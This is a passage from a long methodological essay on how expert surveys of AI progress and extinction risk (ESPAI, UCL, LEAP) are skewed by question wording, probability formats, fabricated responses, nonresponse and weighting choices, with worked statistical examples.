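The answers could also reflect a real difference in belief, if respondents think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A surgeon takes responsibility for a patient, for example, and a respondent may doubt that a machine ever could, despite the instruction to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage in itself. Either way, "researchers expect AI to match humans by 2047" is an incomplete summary. The 2047 date is for tasks, and a similar question about jobs produced a date in the next century, which matters to anyone using the survey to plan for unemployment.

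### Fixed years, fixed probabilities

ESPAI included a second experiment in all its questions about dates. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half were given fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated how likely the milestone was by then. Both halves were describing the same curve, the milestone's rising probability over time.

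When asked about machines doing every task, the group given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years (2040), and the group given fixed years reached it after 34 (2057). To get a single forecast, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged all the curves. The average crosses 50% in 2047, so the survey's best-known date combines the forecasts of two groups whose answers were 17 years apart.

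It is unclear why asking about fixed years produces later dates. One possible reason is that people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% have to accept that it will reach 90%, while people asked for the chance within 40 years can answer 30%. Another is that people given three periods may spread their answers across the middle of the scale.

The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds is more trustworthy than the date itself, because both rounds used the same mixture of wordings. Among people who saw fixed probabilities in both rounds, the 50% date moved about 12 years closer, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 17 years. Even the group that gave later dates in 2023 expected a wait of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. Researchers' expectations did shift in 2023, although these answers don't show whether the typical author had 2040 or 2057 in mind.

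### Three ways to ask about extinction

Every respondent estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, and chance decided which of three more explicit questions each person also answered.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
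| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row describes the broadest of the explicit events. The last two rows should have lower figures, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy humanity, and the next 100 years are only part of the future. Adding the time limit lowered the share by 6 points, slightly more than the 4.6 that chance would explain. Specifying loss of control raised it by 4 points. That is within the margin of 4.7, but the 2022 medians showed the same illogical reversal, so chance is a less likely explanation now than it was then.

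The medians exaggerate these differences. Between the second and third rows, the share giving at least 10% rose by 4 points, but the median doubled. Because people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. A 4-point change could therefore lead to a headline that the expected risk had doubled. The shares are the better figures to quote, and "between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording" is the fairest short summary.

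The phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" creates a different problem because it combines two outcomes into one probability. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future would answer 10%, as would one who sees a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of the alternative. The experiment can't solve this problem because all three explicit questions contain the phrase.

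"Similarly" is also vague. If machines made every important decision while people lived long, comfortable lives, some respondents would count that as severe disempowerment, and others might call it a good outcome. The broad question about AI advances covers both a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help and a machine that escapes control, which call for different policies.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace says she chose the broader phrase to cover every outcome that would amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. She accepts that shortening it to "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because the word may make people think of different causes. The similar answers to the "extremely bad" question don't isolate the risk of extinction, since that question mentions extinction only as an example. AI Impacts could ask one random group about extinction alone and another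 about disempowerment without extinction. Until it does, nobody should quote ESPAI for the probability that AI will kill everyone.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

ESPAI's median respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similar loss of human power, while only 3% of UCL's respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same person could give both answers. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster some day and worry more about faked videos, which are already here. Similarly, a homeowner may put the chance of a serious fire at 1% and pay for insurance, but worry most about the mortgage.

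Other surveys fall between the two. Grace and colleagues report or cite the first four results in this table.

| Respondents | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2,704 people | The chance of an extremely bad outcome | 38% gave at least 10% |
| Computational linguistics researchers, 327 people, 2022 | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% agreed |
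| Computer science professors, 216 people, 2023 | Whether they were optimistic about where AI will end up | 17% were pessimistic |
| ESPAI, 1,345 people | How much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves | False information came first; a catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh |
| UCL, 3,718 people | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |

The fourth row comes closest to settling the matter because it shows that ESPAI's respondents put everyday harms first. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Misuse and misinformation also came near the top in the UCL survey, so the two teams got similar answers when they asked about similar things.

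The UCL figure leaves out everyone who ranks existential risk second. It also depends on what comes to mind when people answer. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) compares letting people name risks themselves with having them rate a list, and concludes that the better method depends on the research question. The report estimated that 9% of British adults mentioned AI when naming threats to humanity unaided, compared with 58% for climate change. Unprompted answers are good evidence of what is already on people's minds, but weak evidence of what they would think about a danger if somebody raised it.

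The coding also makes the 3.4% a low figure to compare with ESPAI, because the UCL team put related worries in separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Some replies had several codes, so the share with at least one of these five worries, including the 3.4%, is between 4.0% and 12.0%. Karanam accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control. But the article's subtitle still says "Our survey suggests not" in answer to whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat. The survey question can't support that answer, because recording one worry per person doesn't show that people have no others.

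ESPAI's figure has the opposite weakness. The survey asks for a number from people who may never have thought about the risk, and their answers don't show how much it matters to them compared with other problems. O'Donovan and colleagues further object that ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty among them, and that the question doesn't let them describe risk in other ways.

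The objection about diversity applies more to the headlines than to the survey. A median of 5% conceals a great deal, but Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers, and 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The objection about other ways of describing risk doesn't account for the survey's 11 scenarios. The objection about privileged knowledge is the strongest, because a percentage looks like a measurement even when it comes with warnings. But UCL's question also hides detail, because it makes each person choose one worry even if they have several.

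A better test would ask the same people both questions, in random order, and let them name three worries instead of one. If researchers who gave a 10% chance of disaster rarely listed it among their three, their probabilities would look like guesses that they don't act on. If most of them did list it, that would suggest the 3% figure was low because the question allowed only one worry. For now, the two surveys together suggest that many AI researchers see a real chance of catastrophe but few treat it as their main concern.

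### Percentages and odds

The most dramatic test of question format so far surveyed college graduates, not AI researchers. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, asked the graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would be the cause. In a follow-up, Karger's team first showed people a list of unlikely events with their odds, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then asked for estimates in the form "1 in X". The median chance of extinction from any cause fell to about 1 in 15 million. According to Grace and colleagues, the estimates for AI also fell by a factor of almost a million.

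This difference changes the result of any policy calculation that uses such numbers. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. The first would justify spending almost any sum on prevention, while the second would justify spending less than many towns spend on road safety.

The test introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so it can't show how much each affected the answers. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an online post about the tournament, disagreed about this. One expected the examples to have the larger effect, since people who see a list of tiny probabilities are more likely to give one themselves. Another thought the format alone would be enough, because people are used to seeing odds like "1 in a million" for lotteries and percentages for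 elections. Randomly assigning respondents to four versions, with and without the examples in each format, would separate the two effects.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that ESPAI's respondents probably did not type 5% when they meant something tiny. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange answers if they meant minute numbers. People who had thought a lot about AI's social effects have probably come across other examples of unlikely events, and their figures were similar to or higher than everyone else's. She adds that, to her knowledge, the result has appeared only once, and that even if it holds up, the lower numbers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

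Her argument rules out rounding, but other explanations remain. The graduates' median was also 5%, and they too could have typed 0 or 1. More likely, most of them had no number in mind and built one from whatever the question supplied. AI researchers know more about AI and have more practice with probabilities. Grace and colleagues say this may protect them, but accept that a similar effect might apply. The evidence from people who have thought longer about AI is weak because, as noted earlier, their worry could just as easily have led them to think about it as resulted from that thinking.

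Her last point deserves the most weight. An estimate of 1 in 15 million makes human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example, and it is hard to believe that the graduates had reasons for that either. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past to estimate its odds from experience, and that we have no theory for deducing them. If so, changing the question format won't produce an accurate number. That weakens the probabilities as forecasts, but ESPAI's simpler finding still holds, since respondents who wanted to dismiss the danger could have typed zero.

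AI Impacts could test how much the problem affects researchers by giving a random tenth of its next sample the "1 in X" version. If the median stayed above 1 in 100, the 5% figure would look much more reliable.

### The panel that forecast its own votes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI progress. According to its first report, in November 2025, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but a reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed that the panel had answered a different question.

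The episode is worth following closely because the three questions involved look almost identical. titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, separates them:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid? The report's main text described the results this way.
- How likely is it that the panel will judge, in 2030, that progress was rapid? A footnote described the question this way.
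- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030? The questionnaire asked this.

titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, takes a person who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of seeing it where there was none. The chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%

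The third question asks for a share of people rather than a probability, so the best answer is different again and depends on how the organisers score it. By titotal's calculation, a person with the same 23% belief should answer about 35% if the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it does in LEAP, and about 20% if it grows with the error itself.

The calculation also runs backwards. Suppose someone expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it anyway if it is not. If this person's answer is 23%, their belief in rapid progress is only

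(23 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 4%

Few panellists are likely to have done this arithmetic during a long survey. The question came with three and a half pages of scenarios, and at least one panellist, an experienced forecaster, has admitted answering the first question by mistake. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its team also defended the design, arguing that a question about the panel's vote can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about what happened. They said that asking about the group also separates a stubborn person's own views from what that person knows of everyone else's. The team didn't think that one question changed much, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

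These are reasonable points, and scoring matters a great deal when judging whether to trust a panel. But they are reasons to ask the third question as well as the first. titotal suggests asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then for a prediction of the panel's verdict.

Even after the correction, it was unclear what the scenarios meant. LEAP offered only "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and its slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One commenter thought the chance of such progress by the end of 2030 was below 1 in 1,000. A member of the report's team replied that some people considered the slow scenario already achieved. People who read the scenario that differently can't mean the same thing when they choose it.

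A policymaker who sees a surprising percentage should therefore read the questionnaire as well as the report. The LEAP team was skilled and careful, but it still described the result of its own question wrongly in two ways.

### Answers that nobody gave

All these errors can occur when real people answer. A survey that offers payment and has a public link can also collect answers from software or from people who invent their qualifications. A language model can write a plausible, reasoned opinion about AI risk in seconds, so a good answer to an open-ended question is no longer good evidence that a person wrote it.

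Invented answers to ESPAI's questions would be hard to spot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's extinction question. The models' estimate was about 10%, well inside the range of human answers, and allowing them more reasoning barely changed it.

A small number of such answers could change a headline. In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. If a share f of the final sample were fabricated and every fabricated answer were 10% or more, the median would reach 10% when

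f = (50 − 47) / (100 − 47) = 5.7%

About 80 fake answers added to the 1,321 real ones would be enough to double the reported median. They would have an even larger effect on a small percentage, such as the 3.4% who named existential risk in the UCL survey.

Language models may also have learned from published survey results. If their answers repeat the findings of earlier rounds, a survey contaminated with those answers would seem to confirm the findings, and readers would take the agreement as a sign of quality.

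That shows what fabricated answers could do, not how often they occur. A survey's exposure to them depends mostly on how people get access to it. ESPAI's $50 payment could tempt impostors, but Grace and colleagues emailed each author a private link, so an impostor would have needed a researcher's inbox. The more realistic danger there is that a real researcher lets a chatbot fill in the form and collects the money. The UCL team also wrote to named authors and paid nothing. The survey of early-career mathematicians spread through group chats, where anyone with the link could answer, but strangers had little reason to because it was unpaid. Surveys that combine a public link with a reward are more worrying, especially if people qualify just by ticking a box to say that they work in AI.

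Trick screening questions catch careless humans better than they catch capable software. Checking identity is a better way to keep out impostors. A team can send links only to addresses it found itself, and ask 50 random respondents to confirm by phone or from a work email that they took part. If five of the 50 can't, about a tenth of the sample is suspect, and any finding that a tenth of the answers could reverse should wait. If an organiser can't say how the survey kept impostors out, readers have to assume that it didn't.

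## Checking what weighting repaired

After fieldwork, a survey team can weight the answers to correct an unbalanced sample, but this only occasionally corrects for nonresponse. In ESPAI, weighting by gender would move the results by a fraction of a percentage point, while a moderate tendency for worried researchers to respond more readily could have moved them by nine points.

### Four ways to weight a survey

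Post-stratification is the simplest method. The team divides the population into cells, such as academics and company employees, and looks up each cell's share of the population. It then divides that share by the cell's share of respondents to get the weight for everyone in the cell. Suppose 60% of a profession works in universities and 40% in companies, but academics make up 75% of respondents. Each academic gets a weight of 60/75 = 0.8 and each company employee a weight of 40/25 = 1.6. If 40% of the academics and 20% of the company employees who answered are worried about some risk, the overall share who are worried is 35% before weighting and 32% after.

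Raking is useful when a team knows the totals for several characteristics but not for their combinations. Suppose the team also knows that half the profession works in Asia, but not how many of those people work in companies. Its 100 respondents are 25 academics in Asia, 50 academics elsewhere, 5 company staff in Asia and 20 company staff elsewhere. Weighting these counts to match the employer totals gives 20, 40, 8 and 32, which puts only 28 in Asia. The team therefore multiplies the weights of everyone in Asia by 50/28 and of everyone else by 50/72. This corrects the regional totals but raises the academic share to 63.5%. The team then matches the employer totals again, which leaves Asia at 49.4%. After a few more rounds, both sets of totals fit.

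Propensity weighting gives each respondent a weight of one divided by their predicted chance of answering, so someone with a 10% chance stands for ten people. A team that has a list of everyone it invited, with some facts about each of them, fits a model that predicts from those facts who will answer. A team without such a list can compare its sample with a reference dataset that represents the population. The method can handle many characteristics at once, but small errors in low probabilities can change the weights a lot. If the model gives someone a 2% chance when the truth is 4%, that person counts for 50 people instead of 25.

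Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) starts with a model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics. Each combination of characteristics is a cell, and the model moves the estimate for a small cell toward the average of similar cells. If only four company researchers in South America answered and all four were worried, the raw figure for that cell is 100%. If similar cells average 35%, and the model treats that average as worth 20 answers, the estimate becomes (4 × 100 + 20 × 35) / 24 = 46%. The team then multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results. MRP needs a separate model for every question and population totals for every cell.

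### The assumption behind all four

All of these methods assume that, within each weighting cell, the people who responded would give similar answers to those who did not. In propensity weighting and MRP, a cell is a group of people whom the model treats as alike. Weighting removes the nonresponse bias if this assumption holds; otherwise, it corrects the balance of the sample but leaves the rest of the error in place.

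In the post-stratification example, suppose that worried people were 1.5 times as likely to answer as their unworried colleagues, in universities and companies alike. The true share of worried people is then 31% among academics and 14% among company staff, or 24% overall. Weighting fully corrected the mix of employers but only lowered the estimate from 35% to 32%. The team could not detect the remaining 8 points of error from its data.

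Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that weighting by a characteristic can reduce bias much only if the characteristic is related both to whether people answer and to what they answer. Weighting by a characteristic related to only one of these does not reduce bias, though it makes the result less precise if the characteristic is related only to whether people answer, and more precise if it is related only to what they answer. They also warn that weighting can move an estimate further from the truth.

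Weighting works well for a mixed panel. In the earlier example of a panel with equal numbers of ordinary AI researchers and safety specialists, 60% put the risk at 10% or more, while the true share in the field was about 31%. Being a specialist affects both a person's chance of being on the panel and their answer. If the team knows that specialists make up 2% of the field, it can give each of them a weight of 0.04 and everyone else a weight of 1.96, which brings the panel's share down to 31%. The weighted estimate is less precise, because half the panel now hardly counts.

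### Weighting ESPAI by gender

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a standard formula for that price:

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / their average)²

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of equally weighted answers that would produce equally precise estimates. The mixed panel has a design effect of 1.92, so 1,000 panellists give about the same precision as 520 equally weighted ones. Little and Vartivarian point out that the formula overstates the loss of precision when the characteristics used for weighting predict people's answers well, since weighting then also removes some of the random variation.

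ESPAI is a useful test because Grace and colleagues describe no weighting in their methods, so their published percentages count every answer equally, and because they measured who took part. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, women made up about one in ten of the researchers invited and took part at about 66% of the overall rate. They were therefore about 6.6% of respondents, and the weights are

women: 10 / 6.6 = 1.52
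men: 90 / 93.4 = 0.96

The average weight is 1, so Kish's formula needs only the spread around it:

design effect = 1 + 0.066 × (1.52 − 1)² + 0.934 × (0.96 − 1)² ≈ 1.02

Weighting by gender would cost about 2% of the survey's precision, which would leave the 2,778 answers worth about 2,730.

To see what it would repair, suppose that 30% of women and 40% of men hold some view. The ten-point difference is invented, though Grace and colleagues did find that women generally expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. Without weights, the survey reports

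0.066 × 30 + 0.934 × 40 = 39.3%

and with weights it reports

0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 40 = 39.0%

The estimate moves by about a third of a point, much less than the survey's margin of error.

The weights are uncertain. Grace and colleagues based the 66% on researchers whose details they looked up, including only about 26 women who answered and 62 who did not. Because of chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%, and at 100% no correction would be needed. The journal paper also compares respondents with nonrespondents. Comparing them with everyone invited instead would make the weights about 1.44 and 0.97.

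The other characteristics that AI Impacts recorded would not change much either:

| Characteristic | Link with answering | Link with views on AI risk | Likely effect of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia | Little change, some loss of precision |
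| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to answer as average | 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of everyone | Almost no change |
| Living in Asia | 84% as likely to answer as average | People who studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10% | A slightly higher estimate of concern |
| Interest in AI risk | Unknown | People who had thought more about it gave higher probabilities | Nobody knows the total to weight to |

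If a fifth of the people invited had at least 1,000 citations, weighting respondents with that many citations up to a fifth of the sample would raise the 57.8% to 57.9%.

Region is the characteristic most likely to matter, and it shows how weighting can make a result less accurate. Suppose 40% of the people invited were in Asia, and that 46% of respondents there gave a high probability of disaster, compared with 34% elsewhere. These three figures are invented, but they fit the survey's overall 38%. Weighting by region would raise the result to 38.8%. If worried people had also been more likely to answer, so that the true figure was 29%, weighting would move the result further from the truth, because the shortage of answers from Asia had offset a small part of the overestimate.

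Demographic weighting would therefore take little effort for ESPAI, and AI Impacts might as well publish weighted figures beside the unweighted ones. But weighting corrects very little of the bias if researchers' opinions affect whether they respond. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the result would be 9 points too high, and weighting by gender would remove about a third of a point of that error, even with the invented ten-point gap between men and women.

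### Better variables beat better methods

An elaborate weighting method can make a survey look more trustworthy than it is. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested how much the choice of method matters. They took more than 30,000 interviews that three companies conducted with opt-in online panel members in 2016 and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality American government surveys, such as the share of people who had voted or owned a home.

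They weighted the samples by raking, propensity weighting, matching and combinations of these, for seven procedures in all. Matching pairs each member of a representative model sample with the most similar respondent and discards the rest. They ran every procedure twice, once with basic demographics (age, sex, education, race and region) and once with political characteristics added (party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian).

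| Weighting | Average error across the 24 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Demographics only, average of all procedures | 7.6 points |
| Demographics and politics, raking | 6.3 points |
| Demographics and politics, best procedure | 6.0 points |

Adding the political characteristics reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points, while replacing raking with a more complex method never reduced it by more than 0.3. Even the best procedure removed only about 30% of the original error. Mercer and colleagues suggest that the panel members differed from other Americans in ways that none of the nine characteristics captured.

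The extra characteristics helped most on questions closely related to them. On benchmarks of political engagement, such as voting, the average error was 22.3 points without weighting. Demographic weighting cut it by 2.9 points, and adding the political characteristics brought it down to 10.6. For questions about personal finances, the political characteristics made the results slightly worse. They also changed findings about opinion, with support for the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law, at 51% after raking on demographics and 46% after raking on politics as well.

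*The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post replying to the study by Mercer and colleagues, agrees with most of it but defends complex methods such as MRP because they can adjust for more variables. Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, because it needs a separate model for each question. The two positions are compatible, since a method that can adjust for twenty characteristics is better than one that can adjust for five if the population totals for all twenty are known. Nobody knows the totals for that many characteristics of AI professionals.

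### Why AI professionals are hard to weight

American pollsters can take totals for age, sex, race and education from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and for voter registration from another government survey. Estimates of party and religion come from large, careful surveys such as Pew's. Raking needs only population totals, but matching and propensity weighting need a record for each person. Mercer and colleagues therefore built an artificial population by combining several surveys and using a statistical model to fill in the variables each survey lacked.

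No official source records how many people work in AI, or what share of them work for companies, live in Asia or have ten years' experience. The closest thing to a set of population totals is Grace and colleagues' data on 958 researchers, which are best guesses from public information. The data describe recent authors at six publication venues, so weighting ESPAI to these data could help correct for nonresponse but could not make up for the engineers, auditors and deployers whom the survey never invited. A team that claims to have weighted its sample to "the AI workforce" should have to say where its totals came from.

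Totals for attitudes are even scarcer, though the Pew study suggests they would be the most useful. For an AI survey, the equivalent of party membership might be how much a person has thought about the risks of AI. In ESPAI, 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal", to a question like this, but nobody knows the figure for nonrespondents. The conference registration form suggested earlier could supply it if nearly every attendee answered a similar question.

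Even that total might not change the results much. Suppose only 5% of researchers reported on the form that they had thought a great deal about the subject, and that every one of ESPAI's 10.3% had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Weighting that group down to 5% of the sample would lower the share of respondents who gave at least that chance from 58% to 55.5%. Weighting would also not correct for any difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents who were equally uninterested in the subject. A registration form that asked directly about the risk would be more useful, although it would leave little need for weighting.

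### How many answers a survey is worth

Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to uneven weights. Assessing selection bias takes another measure, the data defect correlation (ρ), which the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng sets out in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). ρ is the correlation, among everyone invited, between whether a person answered the survey (1 if yes, 0 if no) and whether they hold the opinion in question (also 1 or 0). It is close to zero if answering has nothing to do with the opinion, and positive if people who hold the opinion are more likely to answer.

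The formula for survey error follows from the covariance formula in the discussion of nonresponse, where the bias was the covariance between answering and the opinion, divided by the average chance of answering. Let f be the fraction of people who actually answered, and σ the standard deviation of the opinion, which is √(share × (1 − share)). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of answering is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

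error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

A simple random sample of m people from a large population, all of whom answer, has a typical error of σ / √m. The effective sample size is the m that makes the two errors equal. Squaring both sides and solving for m gives

effective sample size = [f / (1 − f)] / ρ²

In ESPAI's case, 2,778 answers from about 20,000 people invited make f = 0.139, so f / (1 − f) = 0.161. Meng describes a correlation of 0.05 as rather small by conventional standards. With that correlation, the effective sample size is

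0.161 / 0.05² ≈ 65

Counting only the 18,459 people whose email addresses worked would raise this to about 71. At a response rate of 4%, the same correlation leaves

(0.04 / 0.96) / 0.05² ≈ 17

O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from 4.3% of the people they invited to take the UCL survey, so its 4,260 answers would be about as informative as 18 answers from a random sample.

That comparison makes the UCL survey look slightly worse than it should. A correlation of 0.05 requires a stronger link between opinion and answering when few people answer than when many do. If, in both surveys, people who held some view were 1.3 times as likely as others to answer, and opinion split the same way, each survey would be worth about 60 answers.

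Because the correlation is abstract, the table converts it into the relative readiness to answer used in the earlier sensitivity analysis. It uses the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to answer | True share | Correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 36% | 0.02 | 470 |
| 1.3 times | 32% | 0.05 | 61 |
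| 1.5 times | 29% | 0.08 | 25 |
| Twice | 23% | 0.14 | 8 |

In the 1.5-times scenario, which is about the largest effect that one participant in the debate over ESPAI considered plausible, 18% of worried researchers answered and 12% of the others did. The survey's error is then 9 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 25 people. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 1.8 points for the same result. (These effective sizes count only the bias. Adding ordinary sampling error would lower the first to about 410 and barely affect the others.)

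The survey is still useful with an effective sample size of 25. If 38% of a random sample of 25 AI researchers gave a high probability of disaster, a reader could be fairly sure that the view was neither rare nor nearly universal. ESPAI supports the same conclusion, but it cannot support any argument that depends on whether the share is 30% or 40%. The follow-up of 400 nonrespondents described earlier would have been worth about 580 answers if all of them had replied.

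### Why more answers do not help

The effective sample size depends only on the fraction of people who answered and on ρ, not on the number of answers. If AI Impacts had invited 100,000 researchers and 13,890 had answered, with the same correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size would still be 65. The margin of error would shrink from 1.9 points to 0.8 with no gain in accuracy. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Mercer and colleagues found the same pattern in their opt-in samples. When they raked on demographics and politics, going from 2,000 interviews to 8,000 cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error against the benchmarks stayed at 6.3.

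Raising the response rate, f in the formula, helps only if the correlation does not rise as well. In the earlier example of a profession of 10,000 people, reminders doubled everyone's chance of answering, but the result stayed 11.7 points too high because the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.16, which exactly cancelled the benefit of the extra answers. Reducing the correlation is far more effective. Cutting it by a fifth increases the effective sample size by 56%, because the formula squares it. A neutral invitation, or a payment that attracts people with no interest in the subject, can therefore do more good than thousands of extra names.

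Meng shows that uneven weights always multiply the error by a factor greater than 1, so they help only if they reduce the correlation by more than that factor. For ESPAI's gender weights the factor is about 1.01, so a small reduction in the correlation is enough. Weights that vary widely need a much larger one.

A survey team cannot calculate ρ from its own data, because everyone in the data answered. It needs to know the true figure for the population from another source. Meng could estimate ρ for the 2016 American presidential election because officials counted the votes. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large national election survey was about −0.005. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands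 using vaccination data* (2023) applies the same formula to a global survey on COVID-19 vaccination.

The election result is also somewhat reassuring about ESPAI. At a 1% response rate, a correlation of −0.005 means that other voters were about 1.1 times as likely as Trump supporters to report their choice. If opinions about AI affected researchers' willingness to answer by no more than that, ESPAI's 38% would be at most about 2 points too high, and its effective sample size would be more than 400. But there is no official count of AI researchers' opinions to check the survey against, so any value of ρ for ESPAI is an assumption. A report that gives an effective sample size should also give the correlation it assumes.

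The measure also leaves out every kind of survey error except sampling bias, according to *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a study that had used the measure to criticise two very large vaccination surveys. An effective sample size of 65 for ESPAI therefore does not show whether respondents understood the question. The reply also points out that a survey with a poor estimate of a national total can still be valuable for other purposes, such as following trends or comparing places.

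That defence applies to ESPAI only if the bias stayed the same between rounds. The share of respondents giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer in both years, the true share fell from 38% to 29%. The survey's figures would then be about 10 and 9 points too high, but the drop it measured would be almost correct. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer in 2022 but no more likely than others in 2023, the true share stayed at 38%.

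## Comparing probability and opt-in samples

Survey methodologists test surveys of the general public against government counts of how many people hold passports, get vaccinated or vote. They ask about these things and measure how far each survey's results are from the official figures. This gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a survey loses when people volunteer for it instead of being selected at random. There is no official count of AI researchers' opinions to use in the same way.

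### How the tests work

A benchmark is a figure from a source much more reliable than an ordinary survey, such as official records or a government survey that nearly everyone answers. In the 2020 American election, 47% of voters chose Donald Trump, so a survey that put his share at 42% was off by 5 points, and one that put it at 49% was off by 2. Researchers give the same questionnaire to several samples and calculate each sample's average error across many such questions, ignoring whether each error is too high or too low. A fair test leaves out the characteristics used for weighting, because weighting forces a sample to match the population on those.

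*Comparing the Accuracy of RDD Telephone Surveys and Internet Surveys* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2011) compares surveys by nine firms, which each gave the same questionnaire to about 1,000 American adults in 2004 and 2005. One firm called random telephone numbers (random digit dialling, or RDD). Another surveyed an internet panel, a standing group of people who answer surveys regularly, which it had recruited by RDD. The other seven surveyed volunteers who had signed up online or responded to a pop-up invitation.

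After weighting, the telephone survey had an average error of 2.9 points on the 13 benchmarks not used in the weighting, and the random internet panel had an average error of 3.4. The seven opt-in samples had average errors of 4.5 to 6.6 points. Weighting clearly improved both random samples but only two of the seven opt-in ones.

Higher response rates did not reliably mean better quality. The opt-in survey with the highest completion rate, 51%, had the largest average error, while one with a rate of 2% tied for the smallest error among the opt-in samples. The random samples also had some large errors. Government records implied that 78.5% of adults had no passport, but only 69.5% of the telephone sample reported having none. All nine surveys overstated the share of adults who had consumed at least 12 alcoholic drinks in their lifetime, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The benchmark for drinking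 came from another survey, so errors in that survey could explain some of the gap.

*The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* (MacInnis and Krosnick, 2019) repeated the exercise with data from 2012 and more benchmarks. It used the root mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. A survey that is off by 5 points on each of two benchmarks has the same average error as one that is off by 0 and 10, but their root mean squared errors are 5 and 7.1.

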